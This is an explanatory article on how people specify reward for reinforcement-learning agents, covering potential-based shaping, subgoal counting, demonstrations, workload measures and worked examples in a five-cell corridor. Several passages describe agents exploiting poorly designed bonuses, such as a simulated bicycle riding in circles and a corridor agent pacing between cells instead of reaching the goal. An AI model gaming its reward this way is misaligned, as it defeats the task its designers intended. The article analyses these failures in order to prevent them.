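# How people specify reward for learning agents: potential functions, subgoals and demonstrations

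## Reward, value and the forms in which people supply them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward in the long run. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way.

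The obvious way to specify reward is for a programmer to write a reward function, the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that for many real problems, this is as hard as solving the problem itself. Researchers have therefore looked for other things that people can supply and a computer can turn into reward, such as a recorded demonstration, a few subgoals, or a judgment of what the agent has just done.

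### A corridor with five states

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0 and its goal is cell 4. The state describes the agent's situation, here the number of its cell. The agent has two actions, left and right, and going left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. The reward function gives 1 on arrival in cell 4 and 0 for every other step. Arrival in cell 4 ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy in the corridor is "always go right".

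What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 and so has a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. If it arrives on the tenth step instead, the return drops to 0.9⁹, about 0.39. With γ = 1, both walks would have a return of 1, so maximizing return would not favor the shorter one.

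The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For "always go right", the values in cells 0 to 3 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and cell 4 has value 0 because no reward remains to collect. The reward is 0 until the last step, while the value rises steadily from cell 0 to cell 3, so an agent that knew the values could find its way by looking one cell ahead. In practice, the agent has to estimate the values from the rewards it receives.

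A reward that is zero almost everywhere, like this one, is called sparse, and it slows learning in two ways. The first is that the agent must find the goal by chance. If it picks left or right at random, it needs 20 steps on average to get from cell 0 to cell 4, though the shortest path takes 4. The average for a goal n steps away is n(n + 1), so an agent 100 steps from the goal needs about 10,000 steps on average to receive its first non-zero reward. A corridor is an easy case, since any wrong move takes only one step to undo.

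Then the value of reaching the goal has to spread back to the start. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps one value estimate for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update goes half the way, and the agent happens to walk straight to the goal every time. The first walk changes only the estimate for "right in cell 3", which rises to 0.5. The second walk raises "right in cell 2" to 0.225. The estimate for "right in cell 0" stays at 0 until the fourth walk, when it reaches about 0.046, still far below its correct value of 0.729.

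*Fill in the Blanks* (2025) also notes that value functions are hard to learn accurately when so few steps carry any information. To ease this, it proposes using a few successful demonstrations to estimate the values of the states they pass through. In the corridor, one straight demonstration would be enough to fill in all four values by discounting backwards from the goal.

### What people can supply

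A programmer who writes a reward function before training has to get it right for any state the agent might reach. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with systems such as TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and gives rewards as it acts, so they need only react to states that actually come up. Other forms of input keep the reward function and add shaping reward, which is extra reward that speeds up learning. Given demonstrations, a program may use inverse reinforcement learning to compute a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

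| Form | What the person does | Skill it needs | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential function | Scores every state for how promising it is, say 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 along the corridor | Programming, and a feel for how far each state is from the goal | Shaping reward after each step, computed from the difference between the scores of the new state and the old one |
| Subgoals | Names a few states on the way, say cell 2 | Breaking up the task | Shaping reward that a program computes from the list of states |
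| Demonstrations | Performs the task, or steers the agent through it | Controlling the agent, and knowing a good route | Trajectories (sequences of states and actions) to copy, or a reward function that explains them |
| Evaluative feedback | Watches the agent and praises, punishes or scores what it has just done | Judging, with steady attention | A number for its recent behaviour |
| Preference comparisons | Watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better | Judging | Reward from a model that a program fits to the choices |
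| Written instructions | Writes down what the agent should do, say "keep going right" | Putting the task into words | Text, or reward and actions that another program derives from it |

These six rows are only one possible classification. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also lists six types, but they include corrections and "descriptions", in which a person assigns a number to a whole set of states and actions. Such a description is close in form to a potential function. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and classified human feedback along nine dimensions.

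The skills matter because people have them unequally. The biggest difference is between the ability to perform a task and the ability to judge it. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, describe demonstrations as intuitive to give and effective for complex tasks, but the person must be able to perform the task, and a demonstration covers only the situations that arise in it. Many people who could not steer a robot arm around an obstacle can see whether it hit the obstacle, which is all they need to give evaluative feedback. But a score of −1 does not show what the agent should have done, and two people, or the same person when tired, may score the same action differently.

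Comparisons don't require people to assign numbers, and they work even when nobody knows what the best behaviour looks like. They fail when the options are all alike or all bad. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton that has to find a comfortable gait for its wearer, who may not be able to give useful feedback on which of two uncomfortable gaits is worse. Written language is the most expressive form and can convey a demonstration, a correction or a judgement in a sentence, but the machine then has to connect the words with things the agent can perceive and do.

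Methods also differ in how they turn a person's input into reward and in what they assume about the person. According to Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, inverse reinforcement learning typically treats the demonstrated actions as the best ones available. TAMER fits a model that predicts the person's ratings and uses its predictions as reward. With comparisons, the program looks for a reward function that ranks the options in each pair as the person did. It doesn't have to assume that either option was good, so an agent trained on comparisons can end up better than its teacher.

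### Three separate questions

Comparing these forms involves three separate questions. Is the input easy for a person to give? Does it make the agent learn faster? Does it keep the intended task intact, so that an agent that maximises the new reward still does what the person wanted?

The corridor shows how the answers come apart. Suppose a person marks cell 2 as a subgoal and a programmer gives the agent an extra 1 every time it enters that cell. Nothing could be easier to supply, and the agent will soon find its way to cell 2. It will then stay in the neighbourhood. Stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 has a return of about 4.7 from cell 2, against 0.9 for walking on to the goal. Even from cell 3, with the goal next door, the agent does better to turn round. The input was easy and the early learning fast, and the task is ruined. (A theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell rules out this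 kind of damage for shaping reward that comes from differences in a potential function.)

The value function itself would be an ideal potential function for the corridor, and it would speed up learning without harming the task. But a person who could write down the value of every state would already have solved the problem. Okudo and Yamada (2021) note in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that learned values would be an excellent potential function but are not available before learning starts, so their method uses subgoals to approximate them.

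Few studies answer more than one of the three questions. Okudo and Yamada collected subgoals from volunteers and measured how fast agents learned from them. They assumed that people find subgoals easier to give than complete optimal trajectories, and they acknowledge that someone still has to test this by measuring cognitive load. Other experiments involve no people. Abel and colleagues use a program in place of the human adviser, because a person would face a huge amount of work and slow the training down, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* generates all six of its feedback types from an expert model. Simulating the input is a sensible way to study learning speed, but it can't show how hard the input is for people to give.

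Forms of input that are easier for people to give may also help agents learn faster, since people under strain make more mistakes and mistakes make worse training data. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that people perform tasks less well as their workload rises. In 2021, however, they found no work that had directly studied whether differences in ease between forms of input affect what the agent learns.

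Anyone can check whether the agent in the corridor arrives. But Metz and colleagues note that a task like writing a pleasing paragraph may have no true reward function, because people's judgements are subjective and may contradict one another. If so, there is no fixed standard for answering the third question, whether the task has been kept intact.

### How researchers measure ease

Researchers can't directly observe cognitive load, the share of a person's working memory that a task takes up, but they can estimate it from reaction time on a secondary task. While the person sets subgoals or steers the agent, a tone sounds at irregular intervals and the person presses a key on hearing it. The more working memory the main task takes up, the later the key press. This method has the advantage of not relying on people's opinions of their own effort. Comparisons between forms of input need care,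 however, because a person with both hands on a joystick may be slow to press the key for reasons that have little to do with memory.

The other common measures are questionnaires. The Paas scale, introduced by the educational psychologist Fred Paas in 1992, is a single question about how much mental effort the person invested, with nine possible answers from "very, very low" to "very, very high". It takes seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every trial. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) splits workload into six parts: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Separate scores are useful here because pushing a robot arm through a motion might be physically tiring but mentally easy, while writing a potential function is the reverse, and a single total could make the two look the same.

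The System Usability Scale measures usability through ten statements about a system, including one about whether the person felt confident using it, and yields a score from 0 to 100. Cui and colleagues report that workload and usability do not overlap, so the two together may predict a person's performance better than either alone. However, a usability score applies to a particular interface. A polished tool for marking subgoals may score higher than a clumsy one for recording demonstrations mostly because the tool is better designed.

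Self-reports of cognitive load vary widely from person to person, which is a good reason to have each participant try every form of input. Even so, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons found in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* that cognitive load and perceived usability both differ significantly between types of interaction.

Completion time is the simplest measure and the easiest to misread. A comparison may take five seconds and a demonstration two minutes, but the answer to one comparison carries at most one bit of information, whereas a four-step demonstration with two possible actions at each step can carry up to four. The fair measure is the total time a person spends before the agent reaches a given standard. Time also does not measure how unpleasant the work was. Cui and colleagues call for a common measure of teaching effort and mention one attempt, for comparisons only,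 that combines a question's duration with its complexity and its similarity to earlier questions.

### How researchers measure learning speed

Okudo and Yamada use two common measures. Time to threshold is the number of episodes the agent needs to meet a standard the researcher set in advance. Asymptotic performance is the agent's level of performance once learning has settled. An input can shorten time to threshold without changing asymptotic performance. This is roughly what one should expect from shaping reward that preserves the task, since the agent is learning the same best policy, only faster.

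The choice of threshold can change how helpful a form of input appears. In one of the test tasks, the agent has to find a fixed goal in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. With no human help, it took 3.2 episodes on average before it could finish in under 500 steps, 27.7 episodes to get under 100, and 53.9 to get under 50. Its final performance was about 25 steps. Input that helps only in the first few episodes would look impressive at the 500-step threshold but might show little benefit at 50.

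Runs that never reach the threshold can also make a method look faster than it was. In a task with a simulated robot arm, training stopped after 200 epochs (rounds of many episodes), and one method's mean time to reach 80% success was exactly 200 epochs, with a standard deviation of zero. Presumably no run reached 80% and each was counted as 200 epochs. If so, the figure is a lower bound on the method's mean time.

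As Okudo and Yamada apply them, both measures count steps to the goal or successful attempts. This is safer than counting reward, because the agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 would collect reward quickly and never finish an episode. Neither measure includes the person's time. Saving twenty episodes hardly justifies ten minutes of someone's work in a simulator, where episodes take almost no effort to run, but it could easily do so on a physical robot, where someone has to put the object back on the table after each failed attempt.

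## Theory: what the proofs say about potential functions

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn both to keep a simulated bicycle upright and to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

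A programmer can make the same mistake in the corridor. Suppose the agent gets an extra 0.5 for every step right, nothing for a step left, and still gets 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal collects 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 in discounted bonuses and 0.81 for arriving, a return of 2.17. If it shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever, it collects the bonus on every other step, for a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or 2.63. Even in cell 3, one step from the goal, the agent gets 2.37 if it turns back and keeps shuttling between cells 2 and 3, but only 1.5 if it finishes.

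The bonus fails because the agent keeps the reward it received on the way to cell 2 even after it leaves. Shaping with a potential function subtracts that reward when the agent leaves.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of the following form never changes which policies are best. Each state s has a score Φ(s), its potential. For a step from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of the original reward,

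F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it, whatever scores the potential function gives the states. Even a potential function that ranks the states backwards doesn't change which policy is best, though the agent may take much longer to find it.

The proof is short if one adds up the bonuses over a single episode, as Grześ (2017) does in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Along a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, shaping adds this to the return:

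[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so do the terms for every other state in the middle. Only the two ends are left:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so no action can change it. The other term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero if the final state has potential 0, and in an episode that never ends it shrinks towards zero along with γᴺ. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and a policy that was 0.05 short of it is still 0.05 short. Preserving this gap is useful in practice because training usually stops below the optimum.

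The proof in Klassen's slides starts instead from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action under the best policy, Q*(s, a), as the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the best action after that. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so their ranking doesn't change.

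If the shaping reward omits the γ and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. Suppose cells 0 to 3 have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the goal has potential 0. Starting from cell 1, the return with plain differences is 0.53 for shuttling between cells 1 and 2 and 0.28 for walking to the goal. With the γ, the two returns are −1 and −0.19, each exactly 1 less than without shaping, so walking to the goal has the higher return.

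### What "necessary" means

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that the potential form is necessary. They write in their abstract that any other addition to the reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the task. This means that for any bonus that is not a difference of potentials, there is some task in which it changes the best policy, though it may still be harmless in the task at hand.

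In the corridor, for instance, a bonus of 0.1 for each step right does no harm, because finishing from cell 3 is worth 1.1 and turning back is worth only 0.47. With a bonus above about 0.27, the agent does better to turn back. But if the reward for reaching the goal were 0.3 instead of 1, even the bonus of 0.1 would keep the agent pacing forever, since pacing would be worth 0.47 and finishing only 0.4. A programmer who knows the task well enough to do this arithmetic can use an ordinary bonus safely, but nobody can do it for most tasks worth training an agent on.

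Later work has narrowed the gap between showing that a shaping reward can fail in some task and showing that it fails in a particular one. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the original converse relies on an assumption about the possible transitions between states, and that Jenner and colleagues derived a similar result from weaker assumptions in 2022. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task.

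### The ideal potential function

The theorem holds for any potential function, but some help far more than others. The ideal one is the value function of the best policy. With it, the total rewards in the corridor, including the 1 at the goal, are as follows.

| Cell | Potential (= value) | Total reward for a step right | Total reward for a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 |
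| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

The step from cell 2 back to cell 1, for example, scores 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Every correct step scores exactly 0 and every wrong step scores less, so an agent that has tried both actions in a cell can tell which is right by comparing their immediate scores. It doesn't have to wait for the goal's reward to spread back through its estimates.

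In theory, then, the person needs to supply an estimate of the value function, which can be crude. In an experiment that Klassen describes, Ng, Harada and Russell had an agent cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They reasoned that an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 of a step of progress, so they used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. They also tried half that value. They could write down both potentials without solving the grid, and their paper reports that potentials built from distances or subgoals can shorten learning substantially.

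### Order, scale and small steps

The grid estimate was in the same units as the reward, but a person's scores may not be. Suppose someone scores the first four cells of the corridor 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is the right order, and the goal has potential 0 because the episode ends there. Steps right earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 until the agent reaches cell 3. The last step then earns 1 − 3 = −2, while turning back earns −1.2. The theorem still holds, so finishing is the best policy in the long run, but the agent has to learn this even though turning back gives a higher immediate reward. Dividing the scores by 4 solves the problem, because every step right then earns between 0.175 and 0.25, and every step back earns between −0.3 and −0.25.

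*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives a general limit on potential functions. In a task that gives reward only at the goal, with the agent's estimates starting at 0, potentials must lie between 0 and the goal's reward for the first rewards at the end of an episode to encourage the right behavior. The incentive to finish must therefore come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

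Discounting causes a subtler problem. The new state's potential is multiplied by γ, so a small improvement can score below zero. In a corridor of 100 steps, with γ = 0.9 and potentials that rise evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, each step towards the goal raises the potential by 0.01. From cell 10 onwards, that is too little to make up for the discount, so correct steps earn a penalty. Wrong steps earn a larger one, but an agent that has tried only the correct step sees it score below zero and turns to the alternatives.

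One remedy, which Müller and Kudenko take from their earlier work, is a potential that grows by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. If each step forward multiplies a positive potential by more than 1/γ, every such step earns a positive bonus. The true values in the corridor grow by exactly 1/γ per cell, which is why correct steps in the table score 0. People who rate progress presumably do it in even increments (a quarter done, half done), so somebody would have to convert their scores before using them as potentials.

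### A potential function as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler way to describe what shaping does to Q-learning. It compares two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards, while the other instead adds Φ(s) to its initial estimate for every action in state s. The paper proves by induction that each update changes both learners' estimates by the same amount.

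One step in the corridor shows why. Suppose Φ equals the true values and both agents step left from cell 2 to cell 1. The agent without shaping starts with an estimate of 0.9 for this action. It receives a reward of 0, and its best estimate in cell 1 is 0.81, so its new target is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.171 below its starting estimate. The agent with shaping starts with estimates of 0 everywhere and receives a reward of −0.171, so its error is also −0.171.

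The two learners' estimates still differ by Φ(s), but the difference is the same for every action in a state. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates within a state, including always taking the action with the highest estimate and the two most popular ways of mixing in random exploration. With these methods, the two learners behave identically.

In a small task, a programmer can therefore skip the shaping rewards and write the potentials into the table of estimates as initial values. Shaping is still useful when a neural network computes the estimates, because a network's initial outputs are difficult to set.

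The equivalence also explains why a bad potential function slows learning but does no lasting harm. It amounts to a wrong initial estimate, which the agent corrects as it learns. The delay can be large, though. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal as fast as possible. If the estimates start too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the task has no randomness, that time grows only polynomially. When estimates are high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to another. When they are low, the first action it tries may turn out better than estimated, and the agent may keep repeating it.

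Grześ reports a similar condition for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and treats unexplored actions as if they led to highly rewarding states. According to Asmuth and colleagues, shaping preserves this useful optimism if each state's potential is at least as high as the state's true value. For these algorithms at least, a person unsure of a state's value is better off overestimating it than underestimating it.

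### Where an episode ends

The cancelling sum left the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which disappears only if the last state has potential 0. Grześ shows the effect of a nonzero final potential in a task with two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the first exit yields 100 + 10γ and the second yields 1,000γ. For any γ above 10/99, about 0.1, the agent leaves by the exit with no reward.

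His solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this doesn't work because the same mismatch can arise between the states just before the exits.

The rule also applies when an episode ends at a time limit, which is easy to overlook. Suppose each episode in the corridor lasts at most 10 steps, and a programmer gives cells 0 to 3 the potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3 and sets the goal to 0, but doesn't change the potential when time runs out. An agent that walks to the goal has a return of 0.729, while one that never finishes the task but is in cell 3 at the time limit has a return of 0.9¹⁰ × 3, or 1.05. If the programmer sets the potential to 0 at the cut-off, the second agent's return is 0. Cell 3 still has a potential of 3 until the episode ends.

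Devlin and Kudenko and, independently, Lu and colleagues extended the theorem from best policies to Nash equilibria, so that it covers several agents learning together. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. The potential at the end of an episode needs the same care here because, as Grześ points out, a non-zero value can introduce an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

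### Potentials over actions, over time, and from arbitrary advice

People often know what to do in a state without knowing what the state is worth. Someone balancing a pole on a cart can say "if it leans left, push left" but would struggle to assign a value to a pole leaning at four degrees. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials from states to state-action pairs, so that the bonus becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. When the discounted bonuses are summed, the intermediate terms still cancel, but the remaining term, −Φ(s₀, a₀), depends on the agent's first action. To correct for this, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates whenever it compares actions.

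Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can also change during training. The bonuses still cancel if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same as the one added when it entered. Suppose cell 2 has a potential of 0.5 when the agent arrives, and a program then raises it to 0.8. The next bonus must subtract the old 0.5, because subtracting 0.8 would leave an unmatched 0.3 in the return. Under this rule, the best policies stay the same however the potentials change, but Wiewiora's equivalence with initial estimates no longer holds.

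A 2015 method called dynamic potential-based advice combined these two extensions and seemed to improve on both. A person writes any bonus they like, such as 0.5 for each step right, and a program converts it into a potential function. The program learns a Φ over states and actions, starting from 0 and adjusting it as the agent acts, until γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the bonus. The argument for the guarantee was that Φ started at 0, so there was nothing to add back when comparing actions.

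Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw, which is that the agent keeps comparing actions throughout training, after Φ has stopped being 0. Once the program has finished learning, Φ(s, a) is minus the long-run sum of the person's bonuses, so the leftover −Φ(s, a) adds that whole sum to the agent's estimates. In the corridor, the agent would in effect collect 0.5 for every step right, and pacing between cells 1 and 2 would again be worth more than going to the goal (2.63 against 2.17). Adding Φ back restores the guarantee, but in their experiments the advice then no longer sped up learning. Their alternative keeps advice out of the reward and instead biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, by an amount that fades to zero.

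The theorem covers only scores for states, or scores for actions with the correction, so somebody has to put a person's advice into one of those forms. People can't write down any bonus they like and rely on a program to make it safe.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The theorem compares policies by their returns. It doesn't describe what an agent will have learned after a given number of steps, and it assumes the original reward is right.

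For a long time, most experiments with potential-based shaping used grids and other small problems, while engineers training robots relied on ordinary bonuses. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of reward on a humanoid robot at MIT. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to scaling and so easier to tune.

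The theory predicts this second finding. Multiplying a potential function by five changes every policy's return by the same amount, whereas the ordinary bonus in the corridor is harmless at 0.1 but at 0.5 gives the agent a reason never to reach the goal. For an engineer who has to balance many reward terms, this insensitivity to scale may matter more than a few per cent of training time. However, the finding comes from a comparison on a single robot.

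Müller and Kudenko found that the initial estimates explain much of why shaping sometimes speeds up learning so little. They gave a Q-learning agent the ideal potential function, the true values, in a grid of 25 by 25 cells. When its estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged fast but its performance took a long time to settle, and shifting the starting estimates by just 0.01 fixed this.

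In the corridor, the agent can fail despite perfect guidance because its starting estimates are too low. Suppose all estimates start at −1 and the agent's first move is to bump into the wall in cell 0. The shaped reward is −0.073 and the discounted best estimate for the next state is −0.9, so the target is −0.973. This is higher than −1, so the estimate for bumping rises above the estimate for the untried step right. The agent then keeps bumping until a random exploratory move takes it off the wall.

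They fix this by adding a constant c to the potential of every state except those where episodes end. This changes every bonus between ordinary states by −(1 − γ)c but does not change the person's ranking of the states. The right constant depends on the initial estimates and on the reward the agent receives at every ordinary step. In the corridor just described, it is 1. All bonuses drop by 0.1, the target for bumping into the wall falls to −1.073, and the agent tries another action.

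On a grid that gave a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko tested three starting estimates (−1, 0 and 1), each with several shifts. Within 250,000 steps, the agent learned the optimal policy only when the shift matched the starting estimate, even though the potential always came from the exact distance to the goal. The tasks were small, with five training runs for each setting.

When the grid instead gave a reward of -1 for every step, the matching shift worked only some of the time. With a discount of 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, the shift lowers every ordinary state's potential by 20. The terminal-state rule then raises the potential to 0 when time runs out, so an agent stranded far from the goal gets a large bonus. Some runs learned quickly, but others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. The theorem implies that these runs would recover with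 unlimited training, but within the training budget, the terminal-state rule made the best policy harder to find, even though it keeps that policy optimal.

Müller and Kudenko also trained neural networks on two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright and earns 1 per step, they used the pole's angle as the potential. The agent did better with shifts of zero or below than without shaping, but could barely balance the pole with any positive shift. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step. They used the car's speed as the potential, which is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down each time it turns. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts they tried, and did best with the one that cancelled the penalty per step.

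These results suggest that a person who knows the task can rank the states and roughly estimate the distances between them, while a programmer who knows the discount factor, the step reward and the starting estimates can choose the scale and the shift. The first person could hardly be expected to choose the scale and the shift, because the right values depend on details of the learning algorithm that have nothing to do with the task.

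More recently, researchers have begun to use models in place of people to specify potential functions. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains its potential function with the help of a model that processes both images and text, and keeps improving the function throughout training. It relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result that such changes do not alter which policies are best. Learning may not stay fast, however, because estimates that fitted the old potentials may be too high or too low for the new ones. Müller and Kudenko raise this problem and leave it to future work.

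## Theory: turning subgoals and demonstrations into reward

Someone who marks cell 2 of the corridor as a subgoal leaves the other cells blank. Potential-based shaping needs a number for every state, so a program has to fill in the rest.

The obvious choice is a potential of η, some positive number, at the subgoal and 0 everywhere else. The agent then receives γη when it enters the subgoal and −η when it leaves. Okudo and Yamada used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 in their grid of four rooms. With that value and η = 1, the agent receives 0.99 on entering and −1 on leaving. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.99, which cancels the bonus exactly.

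The best policy stays the same, but the shaping reward guides the agent poorly. The agent gets −1 for leaving cell 2, whether it goes on to cell 3 or back to cell 1. In cell 3, one step from the goal, it gets 0.99 for turning back. Cell 3 has a potential of 0, the same as the start, although the true values keep rising as the agent nears the goal.

By Wiewiora's result, Q-learning with this potential behaves as if the estimates for both actions in cell 2 started at 1 and all others at 0. The agent unlearns those 1s slowly, because the neighbouring cells' estimates rise to about 0.99, and after that each move back and forth lowers the estimates by only about 1%. The agent may therefore stay near the subgoal for a long time, and a larger η makes this worse. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Online Learning of Shaping Reward with Subgoal Knowledge*, set η for this naive potential to 10,000, equal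 to the goal's reward, so reaching a subgoal at first looks almost as good as finishing.

### Counting the subgoals reached

The potential that Okudo and Yamada propose instead never takes the credit back in one go. It is

Φ(h) = η · c(h),

where h is the history of states the agent has visited in the episode and c(h) is the number of subgoals it has reached so far, in the order the person gave them. Reaching the second subgoal before the first doesn't count. With two subgoals, η = 1 and γ = 0.99, the two potentials give these shaping rewards:

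| Step | Naive potential | Counting potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the first subgoal | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Leaving it | −1 | −0.01 |
| Each further step on the way to the second | 0 | −0.01 |
| Reaching the second subgoal | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Leaving it | −1 | −0.02 |
| Each further step after that | 0 | −0.02 |
| Going back to the first subgoal | 0.99 | −0.02 |

The −0.01 is 0.99 × 1 − 1, the penalty for holding a potential of 1 for one more step. If the agent reaches the first subgoal and then wanders forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.99, which exactly cancels the bonus it received. The penalties also give it a mild incentive to hurry. The penalty grows with the number of subgoals reached, so the bonuses shrink. The k-th subgoal earns 1 − 0.01k, and the hundredth would earn nothing.

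Along a good route, the potential rises in steps, roughly following the rising value function. It is flat between subgoals, so the agent has to find its own way from one to the next.

A person may find it easy to point to a subgoal in a continuous task, but a programmer still has to define what counts as reaching it. In Okudo and Yamada's pinball task, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the ball has to enter a circle around the chosen point, at any speed. For their robot arm, they allowed a margin of 0.01 around the values that define the subgoal.

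### Why the count has to be part of the state

An agent in cell 1 may be on its way to the subgoal, or it may have already reached it and stepped back. The counting potential is 0 in the first case and η in the second, so it can't be a function of the cell alone. A person could avoid the need for history by labeling every state with the side of the subgoal it is on, but that is nearly as much work as scoring every state.

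The shaping theorem covers functions of the state, so the simplest way to apply it is to add the subgoal count c to the state. With one subgoal, the corridor's cells 0 to 3 become pairs such as "cell 1, count 0" and "cell 1, count 1". The next count depends only on the current count and the cell the agent enters, so the pair is enough to predict what happens next. The theorem applies because η · c is an ordinary potential function over these pairs. The task's own rewards and moves don't depend on the count, so a policy that is best in the original corridor is also best in the enlarged one.

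Okudo and Yamada reach the same conclusion through the cancelling sum, with histories in place of states.

Either way, the agent must keep separate estimates for different counts. Okudo and Yamada describe the state in the four-room grid as a single label and do not mention the count. An agent that sees only its cell can wrongly learn to turn back for a second bonus. Once it has learned to walk straight to the goal, it steps from cell 1 to cell 2 only once per episode, so its estimate for that step includes the bonus. From cell 2, going back to repeat the step appears to gain 0.99η, while the two extra steps lose about 2% of the value of being in cell 2. Turning back therefore looks better whenever η exceeds about 2% of that value. The agent receives no second bonus and eventually lowers its estimate, but it has wasted training time. In the four-room grid, η was 0.01 and the goal was worth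 1, so the bonus was too small to cause this problem once the agent knew a short route.

*Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) describes a related method that makes the count explicit by using n subgoals to divide an episode into n + 1 stages. The program learns a value for each stage and uses it as the potential, so nobody has to choose η. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, the value would settle at about 0.97 for the stage before the subgoal and 0.99 for the stage after it. The subgoal is therefore worth about 0.02 in the task's own units, and an η of 1 is 50 times too large. The drawback is that if the learned values start at 0 and only the goal carries reward, they stay at 0 until the agent first succeeds, whereas a fixed η helps from the first episode, when help is most useful.

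The count of subgoals reached never goes down, so it works better for places to visit than for achievements that can be undone. If a robot arm's subgoals are reaching a box and grasping it, an arm that grasps the box and then drops it keeps its potential of 2η. The shaping reward doesn't penalise the drop or reward grasping the box again.

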